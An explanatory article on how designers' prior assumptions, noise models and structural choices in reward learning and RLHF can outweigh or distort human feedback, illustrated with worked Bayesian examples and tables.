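# When Designers' Prior Assumptions Override Human Feedback in Reward Learning and Fine-Tuning

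## How prior assumptions and human feedback are combined

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour and judgements, whereas older methods needed a programmer to write the objective by hand. The system learns a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or response, higher for better. Good reward functions are hard to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what the right one would be for a household robot or a car in busy traffic, and point out that rewards that look well defined can still produce behaviour nobody intended. People find it much easier to say which of two results is better, and developers used such judgements to train ChatGPT and its successors.

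Reward learning and fine-tuning always combine human feedback with designers' assumptions about which goals are likely, which features of an outcome can matter, how reliably people choose, and where training should start. Whatever a system assumes before it sees any feedback is its prior, whether the designer wrote it down as a probability or built it in some other way. When feedback is scarce or the prior is strong, the system can follow the prior even if the feedback contradicts it.

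### Why feedback alone does not fix a reward

Collecting more feedback often doesn't remove the need for a prior. Suppose a user sees two answers to a question and picks the shorter. The user might like brevity, the shorter answer might also have been more accurate, or the user might have been in a hurry. More comparisons rule out some of these explanations, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards often fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite. The system still has to act, so something other than the feedback must determine which of these rewards it uses. This applies to learning in general, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits an early version of the point to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used "bias" for any basis, other than fit to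 the examples, on which a learner prefers one generalisation to another.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding ten points to every answer's reward, for example, doesn't change which answer is best. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity matters only where the compatible rewards lead to different results. They also describe a case in which comparisons determine the reward almost completely: people repeatedly compare every possible fragment of behaviour and make mistakes exactly as often as a known formula predicts. Only the rewards of impossible events are then left undetermined. The formula matters because it links the frequency of mistakes to how much better one option is than another. If people made no mistakes, their comparisons would only rank the options. The near-unique answer therefore depends on an assumption about people, and it holds only for the environment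 in which they gave the feedback. If the system moves to an environment with very different situations, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

Feedback cannot determine what people want without some assumption about how they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward would be compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The person could be someone who always takes the most rewarding action, someone with the opposite reward who always takes the least rewarding one, or someone who wants nothing and acts by rote. Favouring simple explanations does not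 help, because these absurd ones are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add "normative assumptions", which no observation can supply.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an everyday form of this result, which may look contrived when stated as users wanting the opposite of what they choose. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks one answer over another equal a default tendency plus the product of the real difference in value and the rater's attention. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the recorded choices exactly. A default taste for concise answers is a particular problem because it can fit the usual model of comparisons perfectly and be mistaken for a reward. A rater who would prefer the fuller answer on reflection, but picks the short one because it is quicker to check, can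 leave the same record as a rater who values brevity.

### Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry model

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a prior with evidence, and Ramachandran and Amir first applied it to rewards in 2007, to learn from demonstrations. In the notation of Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with r for a reward and D for the feedback, it reads

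p(r | D) = p(D | r) × p(r) / p(D).

Here p(r) is the prior. The likelihood, p(D | r), is the probability that a person with reward r would have given this feedback, and the result, p(r | D), is the posterior. The term p(D) is the same for every reward, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. The sum starts at the prior log-odds, and each independent piece of feedback adds its own amount.

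The likelihood requires a rule for how people choose. For demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues use the common assumption that people take better actions more often, with a rationality parameter that sets how much more often. Their symbol for this parameter is β; λ takes its place from here on, because β is also the usual symbol for the weight of a penalty in language-model training. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

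P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the formula as a model of a noisy labeller, who errs most when the options are nearly equal. Real choices need not follow the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they do not, fitting the model to unlimited data yields the closest pattern of choices the formula allows, which may differ from people's actual choices.

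For example, a chatbot's designer might believe, at odds of 99 to 1, that a certain user prefers short answers to long ones. The user compares pairs of answers, one short and one long, and the designer assumes that each comparison is right 75% of the time. A vote for the long answer then has probability 0.75 if the user prefers long answers and 0.25 if the user prefers short ones. The first probability is three times the second, so each such vote divides the odds for short answers by 3.

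| Votes in a row for long answers | Odds that the user wants short answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

The chatbot's prior favors short answers by 4.6 in log-odds, and each vote for a long answer subtracts 1.1. If every vote is for long answers, the chatbot still gives short ones after three votes and switches after the fifth. A vote for a short answer adds 1.1 back, so a user who wants long answers but sometimes votes for short ones by mistake will usually need more than five comparisons to get them.

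The 75% figure is also an assumption, and it matters as much as the 99 to 1 odds. If the designer had assumed that users are right only 60% of the time, each vote would divide the odds by 1.5, and it would take twelve votes in a row to change the chatbot's behaviour.

### Four forms of prior

Language models learn from comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. First, developers take a pretrained model, which only continues text, and train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Second, they collect human comparisons and train a reward model so that its scores predict those comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model that outputs a score instead of text. Third, the SFT model, now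 called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract from the score a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference policy.

The standard method for training a reward model maximises only the likelihood, with no prior term p(r). Prior assumptions still enter, and across reward learning they take four forms.

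The designer's 99 to 1 odds are a soft belief. They favour some rewards but give every candidate some probability, so enough evidence can outweigh them. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports a simulation of this in which an observer started with a wrong prior for one of four options, then watched another learner choose among them over 2,000 steps. The observer's errors were largest at first and generally shrank as observations accumulated.

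A hard restriction gives some rewards zero probability. If the chatbot's reward can depend only on the length of an answer, no number of comparisons will teach it that the user wants sources. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that learning systems in general can do without such restrictions. In his curve-fitting tests, a flexible fifteenth-degree polynomial with growing penalties on its higher-order terms did as well as or better than a rigid second-degree one, on both small and large datasets. If that carries over to rewards, a designer can get most of the benefit of a simple reward by making it more probable without ruling out the alternatives, so that feedback can still correct the designer's assumption if it is wrong.

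The assumptions a reward model inherits from its base model are harder to see, because nobody writes them down. The reward model starts as a language model that has already learned associations and values from its training text, and the human comparisons only modify them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on two different base models ranked words for human values differently, even with identical comparisons and training procedures.

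The penalty for departing from a reference policy constrains the final model's behaviour without changing the reward. The larger the penalty's weight, β, the closer the policy stays to the reference, regardless of the reward model's scores. Mathematically, the reference policy acts as a prior over answers and the reward acts as evidence.

Developers often choose the base model and the reference policy by default. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the SFT model is both the starting point of the reward model and the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also gives the SFT model as the typical reference. There are good engineering reasons for this. The SFT model already follows instructions, and Lambert explains that the penalty for departing from the reference policy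 guards against over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the flaws of an imperfect reward model. But these reasons don't show that the SFT model has the right values, and a checkpoint chosen for its competence ends up serving twice as a prior about what people want. Such a prior is harder to dispute than one the designer states explicitly, such as odds of 99 to 1. Christian and colleagues call the choice of base model "as much a consideration of values as of performance".

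### Override and harmless discounting

A strong prior often helps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested an informed prior based on a prediction of which features an existing reward leaves underspecified. This prior beat a standard one at recovering the true reward by 13.0% after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. When the prediction was wrong, the prior set a feature's expected weight to zero even though its true weight was nonzero, so the learner started at a disadvantage.

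A system that acts against its feedback is not necessarily making a mistake, because a prior can correctly discount noisy feedback. Suppose the designer's numbers in the short-answers example are accurate, so that of 10,000 users, 9,900 want short answers, 100 want long ones, and every user votes for the wrong length a quarter of the time. About 197 users will then vote for long answers three times in a row, roughly 155 of them by mistake and 42 because they want long answers. A chatbot that keeps giving short answers to all of these users is right nearly four times out of five.

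Suppose instead that the designer made up the 99 to 1 prior, and half of all users want long answers. About 2,109 users who want long answers will then vote for them three times, as will 78 users who want short ones. The chatbot still gives short answers, which is wrong for 96% of these users. This is override, in which the system acts on the prior although the feedback, correctly read, favours something else. Reading feedback correctly means weighing it by how often people really err and how common each preference really is. The chatbot performs the same calculation and gives the same answer in both cases.

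The right amount of discounting depends on how noisy the feedback is, and estimates of that noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets at 1.4% to 47.8%. If every label were equally likely to be wrong, overturning the 99 to 1 prior would take two consecutive votes against it at the low end of that range and more than fifty at the high end. People are also sometimes inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM, a widely used dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated.

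These figures support some discounting, but they do not show that every unusual label is a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes standard RLHF as treating disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. If some raters want something different, this method treats their labels as errors, and discounting that seems sensible overrides their preferences.

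When a system of this kind acts against the feedback it received, how can anyone tell whether the prior is filtering out noise or overriding what people want? Would more feedback change the outcome, and if so, how much would it take?

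## Beliefs about likely rewards in Bayesian reward inference

How much feedback it takes to overturn a prior is easiest to calculate when a system stores the prior as an explicit probability distribution over rewards. Anyone can then calculate the amount from two of the designer's numbers: how confident the designer was about the reward, and how noisy the designer expected the feedback to be.

### From observed behaviour to a probability for every reward

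Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from how they act. Early algorithms returned a single reward, although several usually fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every possible reward a probability and updated it using the observed behaviour.

The designer starts by choosing a prior. A designer with no idea what to expect can use a uniform distribution between a lowest and a highest value, which gives zero probability to rewards outside that range. If most situations probably matter little, the designer can use a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. A distribution with peaks at both ends may suit tasks with a few goals and many places to avoid.

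The likelihood comes next. Let Q(s, a) stand for the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. The model assumes that the expert takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × Q(s, a)),

where λ is the rationality parameter. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, an expert with λ = 1 takes it 73% of the time, and an expert with λ = 3 takes it 95% of the time. The likelihoods of separate observations multiply, provided that the expert keeps to one way of acting throughout and isn't still learning the task.

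Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. The posterior has no simple formula, so the algorithm draws samples from it. The sampler, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward and proposes a slightly different one. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the sampler moves there. If the new reward is a third as probable as the current one, the sampler moves there one time in three. In the long run, it visits rewards roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so p(D) isn't needed here either.

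The system averages the sampled rewards and follows the policy that is best for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that no other policy has a smaller expected loss. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. The size of each possible reward therefore matters as well as its probability. If a shortcut is worth +1 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%, its mean value is −1.1, and the system avoids it even though it is probably fine.

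They also proved that when the expert acts perfectly and the observer knows the expert's whole policy, an algorithm Ng and Russell published in 2000, which has no explicit prior, gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Its users were therefore assuming, whether or not they knew it, that most rewards were near zero.

In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The Bayesian method used a uniform prior although the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so it worked with a prior that was mildly wrong and very weak.

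### Reward weights and comparisons

Comparisons fit the same scheme. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its designer describes each movement by a few features, such as the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and the tilt of the cup. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and learning the reward means learning the weights. If w is the list of weights and φ(A) lists the features of movement A, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

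P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ × w·(φ(A) − φ(B))),

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up. The posterior for w is the prior times one such factor for each comparison. If the two movements differ only in their distance from the laptop, the answer carries information about the laptop's weight and no other, so the prior alone still determines the rest.

Bajgar and colleagues note that sampling is slow when there are many weights, but faster substitutes can understate uncertainty. One they describe ties its belief about the reward to a single estimate of the best policy, so it shows much less uncertainty than the true posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used PolicyWalk for some experiments, after a faster approximation gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for deciding what to ask next. A system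 that learns in stages uses the posterior from one stage as the prior for the next. If an approximation makes that posterior too narrow, later feedback will change the system's beliefs less than anyone intended.

### How many ratings it takes to overturn a Gaussian prior

When the ratings are numerical and the distributions are Gaussian, the posterior has a formula. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) presents this kind of model as a basic case of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and uses the posterior's expected value as the reward estimate.

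Suppose the designer of a writing assistant has to guess how much a user likes formal answers. Call the true value w. The designer's prior for w is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. The user gives n ratings with average ȳ, and the designer assumes that each rating equals w plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The logarithm of the posterior is then

constant − (w − m)² / 2s² − Σ(yᵢ − w)² / 2τ².

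The peak is where the slope is zero:

(m − w) / s² + n(ȳ − w) / τ² = 0.

The posterior is itself Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Solving for w gives

estimate = (k × m + n × ȳ) / (k + n), with k = τ² / s².

The prior counts as k extra ratings, all of them equal to the designer's guess. This pull towards the guess is known as shrinkage.

Suppose the designer expects the user to like formality, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but the user dislikes it and the true value is −1. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 1, k = 1/0.04 = 25, and if it has a standard deviation of 2, k = 4/0.04 = 100. The table shows the estimates when the ratings average exactly −1.

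| Ratings | Estimate, assumed noise 1 | Estimate, assumed noise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 10 | +0.43 | +0.82 |
| 25 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 50 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 100 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 250 | −0.82 | −0.43 |

With an assumed noise of 1, the estimate reaches zero at 25 ratings and turns negative after that. Doubling the assumed noise to 2 raises this to 100 ratings, even though the user, the ratings and the prior are the same. The assumed noise, like the 75% figure in the short-answers example, affects the weight of the feedback as much as the prior does.

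With 16 ratings and a noise standard deviation of 1, the prior clearly overrides the feedback. The average rating is −1 with a standard error of 0.25, which is four standard errors below zero and on its own would indicate that the user dislikes formality. The system's estimate is instead +0.22, and it assigns a 92% probability to the user liking formality.

The shape of the prior matters too. A Gaussian prior pulls the estimate back harder the further the ratings move it from the prior mean, whereas a Laplace prior's pull stays constant. If the designer had used a Laplace prior with the same mean and standard deviation, and a noise of 1, the estimate would have turned negative at the eighth rating. By choosing a Gaussian that put this user ten standard deviations from the mean, the designer effectively assumed that no such person exists.

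Designers can sometimes estimate the noise from the feedback itself. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) start with a Gaussian prior over reward weights, update it on old comparisons and then collect new ones. They describe a rater by two numbers: how consistently the rater's choices follow the rater's own idea of the reward, and how close that idea is to the true reward. Designers can estimate the first from the data, since an inconsistent rater's choices look more random. They can't estimate the second from a single environment, because they observe only one rater's idea of the reward and can't tell how far such ideas usually are from the truth. In simulations, the method did worse as the assumed values got further from the real ones, but it still beat two earlier methods. It can therefore tolerate moderate errors about the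 rater, at least when the prior isn't also badly wrong.

The formula also hides any conflict between the prior and the ratings. After 25 ratings with a noise of 1, the posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The designer expected +1 and the user reported −1, but the posterior gives almost no probability to either value, because each is seven standard deviations from the mean.

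Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, warn more generally that if two sources disagree because one rests on a wrong assumption, multiplying their likelihoods tends to produce garbage. They imagine an assistant that books flights for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. Her words suggest a reward that subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and her bookings suggest the reverse. The flights on offer cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. The $9 flight is best under the first reward, and the $1 flight is best under the second. An assistant that averages the two rewards would book the $2 flight, which is not the best choice under either.

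They would have the assistant keep open every reasonable trade-off between money and time, and ask Alice before it pays. This is consistent with the proof that acting on the mean is optimal, because that proof concerns a system that can't ask. The drawback of the broader belief is that the less informative a system assumes its sources are, the more it has to ask and the less it can do unprompted.

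### Recovery from a wrong starting belief

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feedback can correct a wrong prior. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to predict from their facial reactions which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. A learner that doesn't know the rewards can use these predictions to infer how the three events rank. In the main experiments, all six possible rankings started with the same probability.

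For an appendix, the researchers started the inference from six priors. One was uniform. The others gave a chosen probability to one ranking and divided the rest equally among the other five. The favoured ranking was either the correct one, its reverse, or one that put passengers first but swapped the two penalties. The researchers then gave the learner predictions from held-out recordings in random order, and repeated the experiment 100 times. With four of the six priors, the learner found the correct ranking once it had enough reactions. The hardest prior to recover from gave a probability of 0.9 to the ranking with the penalties swapped.

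The nearly correct belief is the hardest to overturn, more likely because of the feedback than because of the prior odds. That prior puts 0.9 on a wrong ranking and 0.02 on the correct one, so the odds against the correct ranking start at 45 to 1, but they would be the same whichever wrong ranking got the 0.9. Cui and colleagues found that people's facial gestures followed a strikingly similar pattern around roadblocks and parked cars, so a reaction is weak evidence of which is worse. If each reaction doubles the odds for the correct ranking, six reactions overturn odds of 45 to 1. If each multiplies them by only 1.1, it takes forty. The strength of a prior therefore can't be judged without knowing how well the feedback separates the favoured reward from the true one. In this case the mistake does little harm, because both rankings send the taxi after passengers.

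The learner recovered faster when the researchers gave the likelihood more weight, which has the same effect as assuming less noise in the rating example. They advise starting from a uniform prior unless a biased one is justified. Their test was easier than real use in one respect, because the taxi in the recordings followed a fixed policy regardless of what the learner believed. A taxi that acted on the belief that passengers are bad would rarely pick one up, so it would rarely see the reactions that could correct that belief.

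The advice is sound for six rankings but harder to follow for continuous weights. Suppose a robot takes the short route unless a weight exceeds 0.8, and the designer gives that weight a uniform prior between −1 and +1. The robot then starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the short route. A uniform prior over rewards can therefore strongly favour one behaviour. To avoid this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask that a belief that combines two rewards give similar probability to the behaviour each one leads to.

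### When a strong prior saves feedback

Learning with a uniform prior also takes more feedback than learning with an informative one. Verma and Metcalf (2022) tested an informative prior in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. Their framework, PRIOR, learned to cross an 8×8 grid from a simulated teacher who always preferred the path that stayed closer to the goal. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward, while PEBBLE, a standard method without such a prior, needed 96.

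The prior in this framework concerns only which states matter, not which are good. One part comes from a model that predicts how a path ends, and it favors larger rewards or penalties for states that carry more weight in the prediction. Another part comes from a model that predicts the teacher's choice between two paths. Both are soft penalties on the learned reward, so the teacher's comparisons can still outweigh them.

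In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), a version with only the first part succeeded at least 80% of the time on simulated robot-arm tasks with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed. On a window-opening task, it also did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

The saving depends on the prior's content being right. When the researchers spread the credit evenly over every step, without favoring any state, the advantage over PEBBLE mostly disappeared. When they made the prior so strong that the comparisons no longer counted, the system learned nothing. They acknowledge that the method assumes people care about the same states that matter for the model's predictions. This may not hold for someone who minds whether the arm scrapes the table on its way to the window, since the scrape may not help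 predict whether the window opens. The experiments couldn't test the assumption because the simulated teachers compared total rewards and didn't attend to particular states. The results show only that predictive states were good guides to the hand-written rewards in these tasks.

### A prior built from earlier demonstrations

The informed prior in *Asking Smarter Questions* recovered the true reward faster than a standard one, but it is strong only for some features. It is meant for demonstrations in which people attend to only part of the task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but forget about the person sitting next to it. A standard learner treats the whole demonstration as evidence, so it has to use its first comparisons to correct what it learned from the parts the teacher overlooked.

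The method fits a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations and then edits it differently for three groups of features. It leaves the Gaussian unchanged for features that the person taught well. It flattens the Gaussian for features that the person neglected, so that only the comparisons determine their weights. It narrows the Gaussian to a peak at zero for features that look irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, which will usually be about a neglected feature.

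The gains after five and ten comparisons are averages over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain in any combination was 30.8%, after four comparisons. A variant that narrowed the prior on irrelevant features but kept the misleading evidence about neglected ones improved on the standard method by less. Much of the benefit therefore came from weakening the prior on the neglected features.

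A test with a real robot arm shows how the standard method behaves without this correction. The arm carried a knife through a kitchen, and the true reward favored keeping the knife away from a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard learner still brought the knife substantially closer to it after ten comparisons. The simulated person answering those comparisons cared about the cat, but a belief left over from the careless demonstrations overrode the answers. Scarce evidence contributed, because few of the available movements avoided both hazards, which left few comparisons that could teach the robot to avoid them.

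Twelve people took part in a user study with the coffee task. Each answered ten comparisons on each of two tasks, in four conditions: with and without the informed prior, and with and without a message that named the neglected feature. The prior and the message each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the two together worked best. However, the study gave the system the correct grouping of features, so it did not test how a wrong prior would affect real users.

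The simulations do include one kind of wrong prior. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature, such as the cup's height above the table, as neglected, it set the feature's expected weight to zero, which put the learner at a disadvantage. This mistake is fairly minor, because the disadvantage lasted only until the comparisons had replaced the lost evidence, and a flat prior does not counteract the answers.

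The opposite mistake, classing a feature that matters as irrelevant, would be harder to undo. The researchers based the prior on a language model's answers, asking GPT-5.2 ten times about each feature whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. The prompt told the model to answer no if this was unclear. If most answers were no, the feature's weight got the narrow peak at zero, with a strength proportional to the share of no votes. Six no votes out of ten produce a prior 60% as strong as a unanimous vote. In the rating example, that would lower the number of ratings needed to overturn the prior from 100 to 60, a small reduction for such a close vote. The experiments don't isolate the effect of a wrong vote.

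The message to users can make such a vote permanent. When the robot asks someone to focus on the neglected feature, the method assumes that the person ignores all other features and sets the rationality parameter for those to zero. If GPT-5.2 has wrongly dismissed a feature, the system then learns nothing about it from the answers to these questions, no matter how many answers it receives.

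## Assumptions that no amount of feedback can correct

Feedback cannot raise the probability of a reward whose prior is zero, just as it cannot teach the model about a single feature whose rationality parameter is zero. The reward's probability stays at zero because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Feedback can overcome even a prior of one in a million, though it may take many comparisons.

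Designers seldom assign zero probability on purpose. The zero usually comes from a structural assumption, a fixed choice about the form of the reward or about how people behave. If the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of three features, every reward that depends on a fourth has probability zero. Assuming that all users share one reward likewise gives zero probability to any real disagreement between them. A model is misspecified when the true reward or the true human behaviour lies outside everything it allows.

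### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to a posterior when data keep arriving but the model is wrong. He showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for very flexible models and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. In the notation of reward learning, it settles near the allowed reward r that minimises

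KL(p₀ ‖ p_r) = Σ p₀(x) × ln(p₀(x) / p_r(x)),

where p₀(x) is the real frequency of feedback x, and p_r(x) is the frequency the model predicts if the reward is r. To see why, compare two allowed rewards. Each piece of feedback adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to their log-odds. Averaged over real feedback, that contribution equals the difference between the two KL divergences, so the log-odds in favour of the closer reward grow in proportion to the amount of feedback. The theorem assumes independent observations and a prior that gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the closest reward. Given those conditions, the strength of the prior stops mattering in the long run, but its zeros still do.

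The closest allowed answer is sometimes the right one. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model that wrongly assumes Gaussian errors can still recover the true curve. So the writing assistant's designer, who assumed Gaussian noise in the ratings, could be wrong about the shape of the noise and still learn the user's average taste.

If two allowed rewards are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle, as in an example Berk gives. Suppose a user of the short-answers chatbot has no preference about length and votes each way half the time, but the designer still allows only a preference for short answers or a preference for long ones. Each vote multiplies or divides the odds between the two by 3. After 100 votes, a surplus of ten in one direction is ordinary, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on a preference the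 user doesn't have, and later votes may shift nearly all of it to the opposite one.

### A feature missing from the reward

Suppose a robot carries cups past a woman who wants them kept away from her. The robot's reward has a weight for how low the cup travels over the table, but none for its distance from her. When she compares two movements, she picks the one that passes farther from her 90% of the time, regardless of height. Because of how the arm bends, the farther movement is also the lower one in 80% of pairs. She therefore picks the lower movement in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs.

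If every pair differs in height by one unit and λ = 1, the robot's model predicts she will pick the lower movement with probability σ(w), where w is the weight on lowness.

| Weight on lowness | Predicted share of lower movements | KL divergence from her real choices |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.28 |
| 1.05 | 74% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.32 |

The robot attributes the evidence about distance to lowness, so its estimate of the weight on lowness settles at 1.05, although the correct weight is 0. Each comparison adds 0.12 on average to the log-odds favouring 1.05 over 0, so after 100 comparisons the odds are typically around 160,000 to 1. With a weak prior, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.07 after 1,000. If the woman later sits on the floor, the robot will lower the cup towards her.

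The error depends on which pairs the robot shows. If the farther movement were lower in only half of the pairs, she would pick the lower one half the time, and the weight on height would fall to 0. The robot would then lose its false belief about height, but would conclude that she chooses at random.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied how a real robot arm can learn the wrong lesson when people push it. A person who pushes the arm away from her body may also push it closer to the table. If the robot's reward includes only distance from the table, the robot learns to stay low. The researchers recorded twelve people correcting the arm as it carried a cup. Even when people were correcting something the reward left out, their pushes noticeably changed the features it included, and a standard method would have learned from those changes.

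### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence only in relation to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a likelihood that makes this explicit:

P(c | r, C) = exp(λ × r(c)) / Σ exp(λ × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

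If she saw only one pack, she would have bought it under any reward, so her purchase is no evidence of her taste in packaging. But if the robot assumes that she saw both, and that shoppers choose their preferred kind 75% of the time, each purchase triples the robot's odds that she likes flashy packs. After five trips, those odds have grown by a factor of 243, and further trips make the mistake worse.

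Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes. In each, the robot's assumed set includes the choice the person made and the best option in either set. The classes differ in whether the person could have chosen that best option, and in how the assumed set differs from the real one. They simulated 24 cases of each class on small grids with patches of lava and measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one.

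| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often did no harm. In B3, however, the worst-case regret was 24.7, against 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. In one B3 example, the person had only two routes, both long and both through lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the rejected route but included the chosen one, along with shorter routes with less lava that the person couldn't take. The chosen route was the longest in that set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person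 wanted long routes and lava, the opposite of the true reward. This reversal can't happen in B2, because the assumed set there still includes the worse route that the person rejected.

The negative regret in A2 means that the wrong set helped slightly. Freedman and colleagues prove that such gains and losses cancel on average if the person would give the same feedback from either set and the case with the two sets swapped is equally likely. They suggest that designers err towards large assumed sets, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. However, they drew most of their sets at random, whereas real omissions follow patterns. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra route produced a regret of 0.666, even though the robot's set was larger.

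Comparisons are less prone to this problem because the system has a record of the two answers it showed, but the problem still arises when a rater reads only one of them.

### Errors in the model of human behaviour

Some errors in the designer's model of how people choose are harmless. If the designer sets λ to twice its real value, then with plentiful feedback and a weak prior, the learned weights are half as large, but the ranking of options stays the same.

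An error about patience does more damage. Suppose a person values a reward 10% less for each step of delay, while the robot assumes 1%. Over 20 steps, a reward shrinks to 12% of its original value for the person, but to 82% in the robot's model. If the person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 20 steps later, the later reward must be worth 8.2 to them before discounting. The robot infers 1.2, and more observations of the same kind make it more certain of that figure.

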